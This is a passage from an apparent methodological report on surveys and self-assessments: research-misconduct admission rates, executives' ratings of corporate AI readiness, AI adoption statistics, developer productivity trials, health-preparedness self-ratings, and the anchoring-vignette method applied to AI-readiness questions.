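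The survey also asked psychologists how common each practice was and how honestly others would report it. These answers can be used to correct the admission rate. If 30% admit to a practice, and respondents think only half of those who have done it would admit it, the corrected figure is 60%. For some practices, the highest estimates approached 100%. But the corrected figures depend on guesses about colleagues' honesty. If respondents guessed one-third instead of half, the 60% would become 90%.

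Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that the survey asked psychologists whether they had ever done these things, which is weak evidence of how often they do them. Fiedler and Schwarz also asked German psychologists about frequency, and their own estimates of prevalence were far lower. A survey of AI companies could have the same problem if it asked only whether staff had *ever* skipped a safety test.

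### What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

In their 2022 survey of language researchers, Michael and colleagues collected the predictions that truth-serum scoring requires. After each group of statements, they asked respondents what share of the field would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. Respondents predicted on average that 47% would agree with the statement about scaling up existing techniques, but only 17% did. Agreement that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value was 67%, 19 points higher than respondents predicted. Their predictions were much closer on whether language models can understand language: they expected 49% to agree, and 51% did.

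By Prelec's measure, rejecting the claim about scaling was surprisingly common. Using the average prediction as an approximation, rejection would score ln(83/53), or 0.45, and agreement ln(17/47), or −1.02. However, Michael and colleagues gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever their answers, so the survey measured beliefs about colleagues without adding an incentive to be honest. In LEAP, forecasters also predict how the panel will vote in future, but scoring those predictions does not reward them for stating their own opinions honestly.

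The predictions still provide some evidence about conformity. Most respondents called their field's research dubious even though, on average, they expected slightly under half of their colleagues to agree. They were evidently willing to criticise the field without expecting much support. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to voice such views in public, in which case researchers were franker in the survey than they are at conferences. Some of the mismatch could also come from who took part, because respondents predicted the views of the whole field and only about 5% of it answered.

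The errors also make it risky to correct answers using guesses about colleagues. Experts misjudged their own field by as much as 30 points, and the 5% of respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, about 21 points.

Surveys about AI risk could easily add the same kind of question by asking what share of colleagues would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The answers would show which estimates respondents consider normal, and so which way any pressure to conform is likely to push them, but not how many people give in to it. Someone who gives a low estimate and expects colleagues to do the same may be conforming, or may be using her own opinion as a guide to theirs, which is what the truth serum relies on.

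## How well do executives and officials judge their own readiness for AI?

It is mostly unknown how accurately executives rate their companies' AI readiness, because nobody seems to have checked their ratings against an independent assessment. In the closest cases studied, people rated themselves too highly. Software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and countries tended to rate their health-emergency systems higher than visiting experts did. Even answers to factual questions depend on wording. The share of US businesses reporting that they use AI rose from about 10% to 17% in November 2025, when government statisticians broadened the question.

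### What "ready" means

Executives have to decide what their organisation should be ready for before they can rate its readiness. One may be thinking about selling an AI product next year, and another about an AI agent deleting a customer database. They also have to decide how much preparation is enough, and they may know little about safeguards run by people several levels below them.

Two 2025 surveys by the accounting and consulting firm EY show how much companies' reported readiness for AI depends on the standard used. *How responsible AI can unlock your competitive edge* found that the average organisation had strong controls for three of nine principles of responsible AI. *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* found that the average company had put seven of ten responsible-AI measures in place. Companies can't have improved that much in a few months.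 The first survey counted only "strong" controls, while the second counted steps such as publishing principles or setting up a committee, so both results could be true of the same companies.

The organisations that run these surveys often sell products or services that would make a company readier. This can affect the results even if nothing is falsified, because the same organisations define readiness and set the threshold for it.

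### Cisco's index

Cisco, which sells networking equipment, publishes the best-documented index. Cisco (2023) surveyed 8,161 business leaders responsible for AI at organisations with at least 500 employees in 30 markets. It classed 14% of the organisations as fully prepared, 34% as moderately prepared, 48% as having limited preparedness and 4% as unprepared.

Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* scores each of 49 indicators at 100% for full deployment, 25–50% for partial deployment and zero for no deployment. An organisation needs a total of 86 to count as fully prepared and 61 to count as moderately prepared. An organisation with partial deployment of everything can't score above 50, and Cisco would class its preparedness as limited. To reach 86, an organisation needs full deployment on indicators worth at least 72% of the total weight, even if it scores 50% on all the rest.

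In 2023 the indicators fell into six groups with different weights: infrastructure 25%, data 20%, strategy, governance and talent 15% each, and culture 10%. Suppose that a company scores 60 on infrastructure and 93 on everything else:

0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 93 = 84.75

It misses the top category. If its weak spot were culture instead, it would get in easily:

0.10 × 60 + 0.90 × 93 = 89.7

Infrastructure may deserve the largest weight, but Cisco also sells it. Cisco's *Realizing the Value of AI* (2025) warns companies about "AI Infrastructure Debt" and advises them to invest in infrastructure early.

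Cisco's survey is double-blind, so respondents don't know who commissioned it and Cisco doesn't know who they are. This should stop respondents from trying to please Cisco, but it doesn't affect the choice of indicators and weights or stop managers from shading their answers to look competent or win a bigger budget.

How a report groups the answers also affects how prepared respondents appear. On electricity use, 44% of respondents in 2023 chose "highly prepared", 48% "somewhat prepared" and 6% "not prepared". Cisco combined the last two and reported that 55% were not prepared or only somewhat prepared, but it could have combined the first two and reported that 92% were at least somewhat prepared.

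In each of the index's three years, about 13% of organisations reached the top category, even though AI changed greatly during that period. Self-ratings can't show whether companies made little progress or their leaders raised their standard for full deployment as the technology improved.

Cisco also reports that the best-prepared companies get more from AI. For example, 95% of them track its value, compared with 32% of all companies. But companies scored higher on the index if they had a process to measure AI's impact, so this difference is partly built into the index.

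### Can executives match risks to controls?

EY's second survey tested executives as well as asking their opinion. The 975 senior leaders, from 21 countries, had to choose the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. Only 12% got all five right. Chief information officers and chief technology officers did best, with about a quarter getting all five, compared with 11% of chief risk officers, 6% of chief executives and 3% of chief marketing officers.

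Counting only the respondents who answered all five questions correctly is a harsh way to score a test. If the questions were equally hard and a respondent's answers were independent, 12% would get everything right when the chance of answering each question correctly was about 65%, because 0.65⁵ is roughly 0.12. On the same assumptions, marketing chiefs would get 50% of the individual answers right and technology chiefs 76%, which is a real difference but proportionally much smaller than 3% against 25%. EY's press release, *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes*, makes the result sound worse by reporting that "on average" only 12% answered correctly, which readers could take as the success rate for a single question.

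The test results weaken executives' confident answers about their companies as evidence, but don't directly contradict them. The clearest statements of confidence come from the earlier survey, in which a third of senior executives, but only one in five chief executives, thought they had AI risks under control, an EY representative told Euronews (2025). We learn little from that belief if the executive who holds it can't tell which control addresses which risk. However, different people may have answered the two surveys, and a company can have excellent controls that its head of marketing doesn't understand.

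In the first survey, EY praised chief executives as the leaders least likely to overstate the strength of their controls, but in the second they scored near the bottom of the test. This suggests that modesty is not a reliable sign of good judgement. Perhaps they were cautious because they were aware that they knew little. EY could check this by asking the same people to rate their controls and then take the test.

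EY also relies on a loose comparison in the first survey when it concludes that executives' confidence is misplaced. Sixty-three per cent of executives thought they were well aligned with consumers on AI, but for most principles of responsible AI, consumers were about twice as likely as executives to worry that companies would fail to uphold them. EY may be right, but an executive who knows about a safeguard can reasonably worry less than a customer who has never heard of it. EY itself suggests that companies may be failing to communicate what they do.

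The second survey also found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were more likely to report better revenue growth, cost savings and employee satisfaction. But the same executive reported both these responsible AI safeguards and the benefits, so anyone inclined to describe their company favourably would report more of both. The two would then be correlated even if the safeguards achieved nothing.

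### Does the business use AI?

A company either uses AI or it doesn't, but surveys published in 2026 put the share that does at anywhere from 17% to 89%.

The lower figures come from a Census Bureau survey that goes out every two weeks. From September 2023 to October 2025, the bureau asked US businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it changed the question to cover use in any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the rate had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old question, then rose to 17% under the new one.

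The survey switched every business to the new wording at the same time instead of running a split ballot, so the 7-point jump includes some real growth. But the old question had recorded a rise of only about 3 points between early 2025 and the autumn, or less than half a point a month, so nearly all of the jump must come from the wording. The new question covers more uses of AI, so this isn't strictly a framing effect. A restaurant that uses AI only to write advertisements should answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

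The jump was smaller than European data suggested. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists used that ratio to predict a US rate of 34%, twice the rate measured with the new question. They suspect that firms report more AI use in the European survey because it lists eight specific technologies, which could remind respondents of uses they would overlook when answering a general question. Some US businesses may also have counted marketing or office work when answering the old question, which would have made the jump smaller.

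The rate has continued to rise since then. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of US businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% did in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Recent use is much higher among businesses with at least 250 employees, at 40.7%, according to a chart by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

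The consulting firm McKinsey reports a far higher figure. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, and 89% reported regular use of AI in at least one business function. More than a third of the participants worked for organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, whereas most US businesses are very small.

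McKinsey also counts people, while the official survey counts businesses. If one company with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not, only 10% of the companies use AI, but 92% of the employees work for one that does. The effect is smaller in the real data. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

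| Survey | Who is in it | Question | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | as above | as above | 32% |
| Kent Applied, from official data | US businesses, September to October 2026 | any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison, from official data | US businesses with at least 250 employees, to October 2026 | as above | 40.7% |
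| Tinkoff and colleagues | employees and executives, May to June 2026 | regular use in at least one function | 89% |

Differences between the questions can't explain much of the remaining gap between 41% and 89%, because McKinsey's "regular" use criterion is, if anything, stricter. The rest of the gap probably comes from who takes part in a survey about AI. Comparing McKinsey's results across years also requires care, because its definition of AI use has changed several times since 2017.

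Executives are less positive about AI's results than about its use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Executives trying to make their companies look good would probably have reported larger effects.

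Executives also predict some things better than others. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and Federal Reserve (2026) economists note that use at the end of June matched those plans. But in 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, about double the share that later reported a reduction. This may be because a firm can usually buy software if it plans to, while job cuts depend on whether the software does what the firm hopes.

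### Perceived and measured speed

METR's early-2025 trial compared developers' estimates of how much time AI saved them with the measured effect (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

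The measured times were also self-reported by the developers, and METR had screen recordings of many of the tasks. The developers could keep a usable record of their hours, but they badly misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Rating readiness resembles making that estimate, because respondents must judge how their organisation would cope with something that hasn't happened.

That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It cut the new developers' time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

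METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. The developers' beliefs about AI affected the study that was meant to test those beliefs. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant compared doing too much without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing to take part.

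In its survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR found that perceived gains also depend on the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be honest, since a researcher may build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week but isn't worth a week's work. However, two of the questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers and didn't. METR doubted the highest estimates, but had very few cases to examine. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and only two of them had public work that METR could inspect.

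AI companies have used such self-reports as evidence of how quickly AI is accelerating their own research. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using its Claude models in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. For a year earlier, they recalled using Claude in 28% of their work and a 20% productivity gain. The responses weren't anonymous, and the team acknowledges that staff may have inflated their praise of the company's product and misremembered the previous year.

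A 50% gain means each piece of work takes about two-thirds as long. METR's developers thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers underestimated the time by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, they gained nothing, since 0.67 × 1.5 is about 1. That is probably too pessimistic. The staff were using newer tools and choosing which tasks to give them, and the number of code changes each engineer completed per day had risen by 67% when the company adopted its coding agent. But that number isn't a reliable check either because, as Becker and colleagues point out, developers can split the same work into more pieces. The staff also estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI, and some of that work was only nice to have.

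### Surveys of officials and rankings of governments

Surveys of officials are more useful when they ask what an organisation has done instead of how ready officials feel. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, and 37% of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. Seventy per cent said a lack of skills was a barrier. Bodies that expect an auditor to read their answers have good reason to be careful with factual claims, but reporting a skills shortage can also help them argue for more funding.

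Researchers can also check leaders' self-assessments by asking more junior staff. Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 938 people working in British public services such as health and education, and only 32% felt their workplace had clear guidance on generative AI. If their managers had rated the same guidance, comparing the answers could have shown whether it was reaching the staff meant to follow it.

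International assessments of government readiness mainly use outside indicators or answers to questionnaires. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rely mainly on outside indicators, such as internet access, education statistics and published strategies. For UNESCO's readiness assessment, a national team completes a long questionnaire, usually with an independent expert. Since 2022, the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, which covers digital government in general, has relied largely on officials' answers to an online survey.

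Outside indicators stop a government from simply giving itself high marks, but they still include some opinion because some of the underlying statistics come from surveys of executives. They also favour what outsiders can easily see, so a ministry gets credit for publishing an AI strategy whether or not anyone follows it.

### The precedent of health emergencies

Governments have been rating their readiness for epidemics for much longer than their readiness for AI. Under the International Health Regulations, countries report every year to the World Health Organization on their capacity to detect and handle health emergencies. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the organisation added a voluntary alternative, the joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts visit a country and score it from 1 to 5.

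Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz compared countries' self-ratings with joint external evaluations in 2018 and found that countries tended to score themselves higher. The gap is hard to express as one number because the two methods use different indicators and a country may have completed them in different years. It may also understate how optimistic self-ratings are. The external evaluators start from the country's own assessment and agree the final scores with its officials, so their scores are partly self-ratings too. Countries that volunteer for an evaluation may also be more candid than those that don't.

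Najmul Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that even the more critical scores, from joint external evaluations, were not correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. A larger study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found that indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates, but the indices hardly measured it. The self-ratings covered many of the same topics as the external evaluations, so they are unlikely to have predicted outcomes much better.

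Some of this failure may come from the data on deaths. Countries with good surveillance count more of their deaths, and rich countries have older populations, so well-prepared countries could look worse than they were. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile from public information, had lower excess mortality. But the index had ranked the United States first in the world in 2019, and a larger share of its population then died than in most other rich countries.

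## Do anchoring vignettes make ratings comparable between respondents?

Anchoring vignettes make ratings more comparable if respondents judge the hypothetical cases by the standard they apply to themselves, and if they all understand those cases the same way. Correcting ratings with vignettes reversed an implausible ranking in a comparison of political influence in China and Mexico. But in a study of older people in England, tests rejected both conditions, and the correction moved self-ratings slightly further from measured health.

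An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical case that every respondent rates. Vignettes could help with readiness self-ratings, because two officials who both give their agency a 3 may disagree about what a 3 means. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) asked people to rate themselves and then several hypothetical people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same hypothetical people, so differences between respondents in those ratings should come from differences in their standards.

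### Two officials and two hypothetical agencies

Suppose two officials rate how prepared their agencies are for a serious AI failure, from 1 ("not at all prepared") to 5 ("fully prepared"). They also rate a hypothetical agency with weak safeguards and another with strong ones.

| | Own agency | Weak agency | Strong agency | Position of own agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 4 | 3 | 5 | between the two |
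| Official B | 3 | 1 | 2 | above both |

B's agency looks better prepared than A's when each is measured against the same two cases, even though A's has the higher raw rating. A judges generously and gives even the weak agency a 3, while B judges strictly and gives the strong agency only a 2.

The simplest version of the method replaces each self-rating with its position among the cases. Two cases give five positions: below the weak agency (1), equal to it (2), between the two (3), equal to the strong agency (4) and above it (5). A's agency gets a 3 and B's gets a 5. In general, *J* cases give 2*J* + 1 positions, so the three cases in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* turn a five-point scale into a seven-point one.

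King and colleagues also show what happens if we treat the ratings as exact measurements. With the weak agency set at 0 and the strong one at 1:

adjusted rating = (own − weak) / (strong − weak)

Official A: (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5

Official B: (3 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 2

This puts A's agency halfway between the weak and strong agencies, and B's above the strong one by the same distance that separates the two. B's score is fragile, because rating his own agency one point higher would have raised it to 3. The five positions don't have this problem because they use only the order of the ratings.

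Either way, the adjustment only makes the officials' beliefs comparable. If B wrongly thinks his staff could shut down a failing system in minutes, his agency will still rank above the strong one.

### Ties and reversed cases

Some respondents give two hypothetical agencies the same rating. Suppose Official C gives a 4 to her own agency and to both hypothetical ones. Her agency then equals the weak one (position 2) and the strong one (position 4), so its position could be 2, 3 or 4. If she had given her own agency a 5, its position would be clear despite the tie, because it would be above both.

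Reversed cases can lose more information. Official D gives the weak agency a 4, the strong one a 2 and his own a 3. He has rated his agency below the weak one and above the strong one, which is compatible with any of the five positions. King and colleagues group reversed cases and treat them as ties.

D may have been careless, may sincerely disagree about which agency is stronger, or may have found the cases hard to picture. *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions* suggests that people judge cases more accurately when the cases resemble their own situation, and that this could help explain ties and inconsistent orderings. An official whose agency uses AI only to summarise documents may see little difference between two regulators that run fleets of AI agents.

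### Estimating the thresholds

Finding each respondent's position among the cases requires everyone to rate every case, and it loses information whenever there is a tie. King and colleagues therefore also offer a statistical model. It assumes that respondents perceive their own level with some random error, and then compare it with a set of personal thresholds:

perceived level = actual level + random error

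answer = *k* if the perceived level lies between thresholds *k* − 1 and *k*

On an underlying scale from 0 to 100, A might start giving a 4 at 50, while B might not do so until 80. An agency at 60 then gets a 4 from A and at most a 3 from B. King and colleagues illustrate the same idea with age. If a survey asked people whether they were young, middle-aged or elderly instead of their date of birth, "elderly" might start at 40 in a country with low life expectancy and much later in a rich one.

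The model lets both the actual level and the thresholds vary with characteristics such as country, age and education. Self-ratings alone can't separate the two, because a group that reports high readiness may be well prepared or may have low thresholds. But every group also rates the same cases, so any systematic difference between groups in those ratings must come from the thresholds. The model then applies those thresholds to the self-ratings.

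This makes the method cheaper, because only some respondents have to rate the cases. But the survey has to record characteristics that predict people's standards. If two officials of the same age, education and department differ in strictness for some other reason, the basic model gives them identical thresholds. The model also needs a large sample. King and colleagues tested it on simulated surveys with 2,000 respondents. With only fifty officials, it would be better to show everyone all the cases and use the simple positions.

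### The two assumptions

The first assumption is response consistency, that each respondent uses the scale in the same way for themselves and for the hypothetical cases. Response styles fit this assumption fairly well, because someone who habitually agrees with statements or picks the ends of a scale will probably do so for the cases too. Vignettes can therefore reduce the effects of these habits without the reversed statements that balanced keying requires.

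Social desirability bias violates the assumption that respondents rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. An official may want her own agency to look good but has no reason to flatter a fictional one. Suppose she privately thinks her agency deserves a 2 and honestly rates the weak and strong fictional agencies at 3 and 5. If she reports a 4 for her own agency, the method places it between the two instead of below the weak one, so the two points she added remain uncorrected. The same happens if she sincerely overrates her agency but judges others accurately.

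The second assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same level in each vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues found a problem with this when they considered asking people to rate the health of someone who can run 20 kilometres. Some people who tested the question in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres. An AI vignette could fail in a similar way, because one official may think "a person approves every decision" describes a strong safeguard, while another, who has watched colleagues approve hundreds of decisions an hour, may think it weak.

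Neither assumption has to hold perfectly for the correction to help. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, points out that subtracting one bias from another leaves:

remaining bias = bias in the self-rating − bias in the ratings of the cases

If a generous standard adds 1 point to an official's self-rating and 0.6 points to her ratings of the cases, the correction reduces the bias from 1 point to 0.4. It helps whenever the two biases have the same direction and the bias in the case ratings is less than twice the bias in the self-rating. But if the self-rating is only 0.3 points too high and the case ratings are 1 point too high, the correction increases the size of the bias from 0.3 points to 0.7 and reverses its direction. The guide argues that this will be rare, because the same person with the same habits gives both kinds of rating.

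### Results from other fields

King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

Respondents also rated the influence of five hypothetical people who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least influence, Moses, can't vote, thinks that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. In the statistical model, the correction turned a Chinese lead of 0.67 standard deviations into a Mexican lead of 0.36. Chinese respondents had lower thresholds throughout the scale, so they gave the same small amount of influence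 a higher rating than Mexican respondents did.

The researchers had no objective measure of political influence to check this result against, so its plausibility rests on what they already knew about the two countries. They could check the correction for eyesight, because half of the respondents to surveys in China and Slovakia took an eye test. The Chinese respondents had considerably worse vision. On average, they saw at 6 metres what a person with normal vision would see at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovaks. The uncorrected self-ratings showed no significant difference between the countries. After correction, the ratings showed Chinese vision to be worse by 0.46 standard deviations, which agrees with the eye test.

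*Anchoring Vignettes* overstates this success by saying that the raw ratings showed exactly the reverse of the eye test, when the published figures show a tie. The check also compared only one pair of countries, so a correction that shifted the gap at random would have gone the right way half the time.

The size of a correction can also depend heavily on which vignettes are used. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007), in *Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability*, tried to explain why Dutch people report far more work-limiting health problems than Americans, although most of the diseases compared were more common in the United States. They used 15 vignettes about emotional problems, pain and heart disease. One describes a worker who occasionally has back pain but has had none for several months. Thirty-eight per cent of Americans said this person had no work limitation, compared with 25%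 of the Dutch.

Kapteyn and colleagues then estimated how many Dutch people aged 51 to 64 would report a work disability if they used American thresholds:

| Vignettes used for the correction | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 22.7% |
| All 15 | 28.3% | 22.8% |
| Emotional problems only | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Pain only | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Heart disease only | 32.9% | 22.8% |

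With all 15 cases, different standards explain more than half of the original 13-point gap. They explain nearly all of it with only the cases about emotional problems, and less than a quarter with only those about heart disease. Kapteyn and colleagues had expected standards to differ most for the most subjective conditions. By the same logic, a correction based on cases about "responsible AI culture" could be much larger than one based on cases about backup systems, and neither would be right for readiness as a whole.

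Small details in the cases also affect the ratings. Respondents judged a person with a man's name to be more limited than a person with a woman's name and the same symptoms. The team assigned the names at random, so this didn't distort the comparison between countries.

In the World Health Survey, people rated their experiences of health care. *Vignettes and Health Systems Responsiveness in Cross-Country Comparative Analyses* reports that using vignettes to correct these ratings changed countries' rankings substantially. But a large change isn't evidence that the new ranking is more accurate.

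The 2012 round of PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds' skills, used vignettes for students' ratings of their teachers. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes the three hypothetical teachers in these vignettes. The most supportive sets mathematics homework every other day and always returns it before examinations. The next sets it weekly and also returns it before examinations, and the least supportive sets it weekly and never returns it in time. Students said how far they agreed that each teacher was concerned about students' learning. A student who tends to agree with everything would agree about all three teachers, and those answers would reveal the tendency.

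Patrick Kyllonen and Jonas Bertling, who worked on the PISA questionnaires, reported that the correction turned a negative relationship between countries' ratings of teacher support and their mathematics results into a positive one. We would expect this if teacher support helps students learn and the raw ratings mostly reflected national habits of answering. But students need to read carefully to put the three teachers described in the vignettes in the intended order. If weaker readers give more tied or reversed ratings, and analysts give ambiguous answers the lowest score they allow, the adjusted ratings will rise with achievement even if support makes no difference.

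### Direct tests of the assumptions

Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*, using data from a long-running study of ageing in England. The analysis included 1,782 people who had rated their own memory and concentration, and 1,280 who had rated their own mobility. They had also rated three hypothetical people in each area. The researchers could compare these ratings with nine tests of mental skills and with measures of mobility such as walking speed.

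If everyone sees the same level in each vignette, every group must also see the same distance between any two vignettes. Bago d’Uva and colleagues found that this distance varied with respondents' characteristics, both for memory and concentration (p < 0.001) and for mobility (p = 0.001). For instance, respondents with different levels of education disagreed about how much worse one person was than another. The test can reject the assumption but can't confirm it, because it would miss a group that saw all three people as more impaired by the same amount.

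To test response consistency, the team also estimated people's thresholds without the vignettes. If two groups have the same test results but rate themselves differently, they must have different thresholds. These thresholds should match those estimated from the vignettes, but they didn't for memory and concentration (p = 0.003) or for mobility (p < 0.001).

That comparison assumes the tests capture every relevant difference in health between groups. The team therefore ran a weaker version that compares only the distances between thresholds and doesn't need this assumption. It still rejected response consistency for mobility (p = 0.026), but not for memory and concentration (p = 0.287).

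The closest parallel to officials is people under 65 who weren't working. They reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test results implied, but they didn't rate the hypothetical people's problems as more severe. Bago d'Uva and colleagues had predicted this, because people may exaggerate a health problem to justify not having a job. The pattern did not appear for mobility. Officials rating their own agencies have the opposite incentive, to understate problems, but vignettes would also miss this bias because it wouldn't affect how officials rate hypothetical agencies.

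The correction also lowered the correlation between self-ratings and an index of the test results, from 0.51 to 0.46 for memory and concentration and from 0.42 to 0.40 for mobility.

The study's result for ethnic minorities is less solid. Vignettes and health measures implied opposite corrections for them, but only about 20 people in one sample and 15 in the other were not white. The study's main conclusion, that response consistency fails, doesn't depend on this result alone, since response consistency also failed for differences in wealth in both areas.

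The same study's check that respondents ordered the cases as intended is also weaker than it looks. About 94% did, but the researchers counted ties as correct and had merged the three most severe answers into one. At least five in six respondents gave the two people with the worst mobility the same rating, so they had little chance to get the order wrong.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues partly defend the method. Their tests are demanding, and a researcher may only need to know the direction of a bias. For age and employment, the vignettes moved the results in the same direction as the health measures did. The wording of the vignettes may also help explain the poor results, since phrases such as "often makes mistakes" are as open to interpretation as the answers they are meant to correct. The team cites a study by Arthur van Soest and colleagues in which vignettes worked better, bringing people's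 ratings of their drinking closer to an objective measure, perhaps because drinking is a narrower subject than cognition.

### Experts who rate countries and parties

Experts who rate something other than themselves have less reason to judge it by a different standard from the one they apply to the vignettes. Two political science projects have used vignettes with such experts.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) collects ratings of political institutions from thousands of country experts and aims for at least five per country on each question. Most of them rate only one country. If Norway's experts are strict and Nigeria's are generous, the raw scores will understate the difference between the two countries. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate additional countries, and has also asked them to rate hypothetical ones. Rating a hypothetical country takes less time and requires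 no knowledge of a foreign political system.

V-Dem's statistical model estimates separate thresholds for each expert, but starts by assuming that experts on the same country have similar ones. It also gives more weight to experts whose ratings fit with those of others. This reduces the influence of careless experts, but also of an expert who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place Europe's parties on scales such as economic left to right. The 2010 survey also included vignettes describing three hypothetical parties for them to place. Ryan Bakker and colleagues reported in 2014 that the experts' placements on the economic scale were broadly comparable across countries. Vignettes are still useful when ratings are already comparable, because they show that a suspected problem is small.

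The same result may not hold for AI specialists, because political scientists share decades of literature on what economic left and right mean, while "prepared for AI" has no settled meaning. The V-Dem design would suit a survey in which specialists from several countries rate how well their own governments or AI companies manage risk. It would be of little use for forecasts of years and probabilities, which don't depend on what a point on a rating scale means.

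### Writing cases for AI readiness

A set of cases should cover only one aspect of readiness, because an agency can be good at one aspect and bad at another. The following invented set covers how an agency deals with a failure. All three agencies have about 500 staff and use an AI agent to decide benefit claims.

| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the agent off | only the supplier can, within two days | own technicians can, within four hours on working days | own technicians can, within ten minutes at any time |
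| Last practice | never | 18 months ago | within the last three months |
| Claims that staff could handle without AI | none | half | all urgent ones, the same day |

Respondents would answer the same question about the agency in each case and about their own: "How prepared is this agency for a serious failure of its AI system?" The cases are meant to measure differences in how respondents interpret the question, so they use numbers and named tasks instead of words such as "adequate" or "robust", which respondents would also interpret differently. All three features improve together, so respondents should agree on the order of the cases even if they weigh the features differently. Data security or staff skills would need their own question and cases.

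The agency's size and use of AI should match the respondent's own situation as closely as possible. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises keeping everything except the level being measured close to the respondent, so that people judge the case by the same standard as themselves. It also recommends spreading the cases across the range of likely self-ratings. If the strong agency were perfect and the weak one had no safeguards, nearly all respondents would rate themselves somewhere in between, and the adjusted ratings would barely distinguish between them. A pilot survey can reveal this problem, and King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for choosing among candidate cases.

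Researchers have disagreed about the order of the questions. *Anchoring Vignettes* recommends asking for the self-rating first, because the cases would influence it. Daniel Hopkins and Gary King argued a year later, in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, that this influence can be useful because the cases help communicate what the question means. A further risk with officials is that reading about the strong agency first would show them which answer looks good, so a survey could randomise the order and compare the self-ratings.

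Hopkins and King found in telephone and online surveys that direct comparisons produced less consistent and less informative answers. An example of a direct comparison would be showing officials one agency and asking whether theirs is better or worse prepared.

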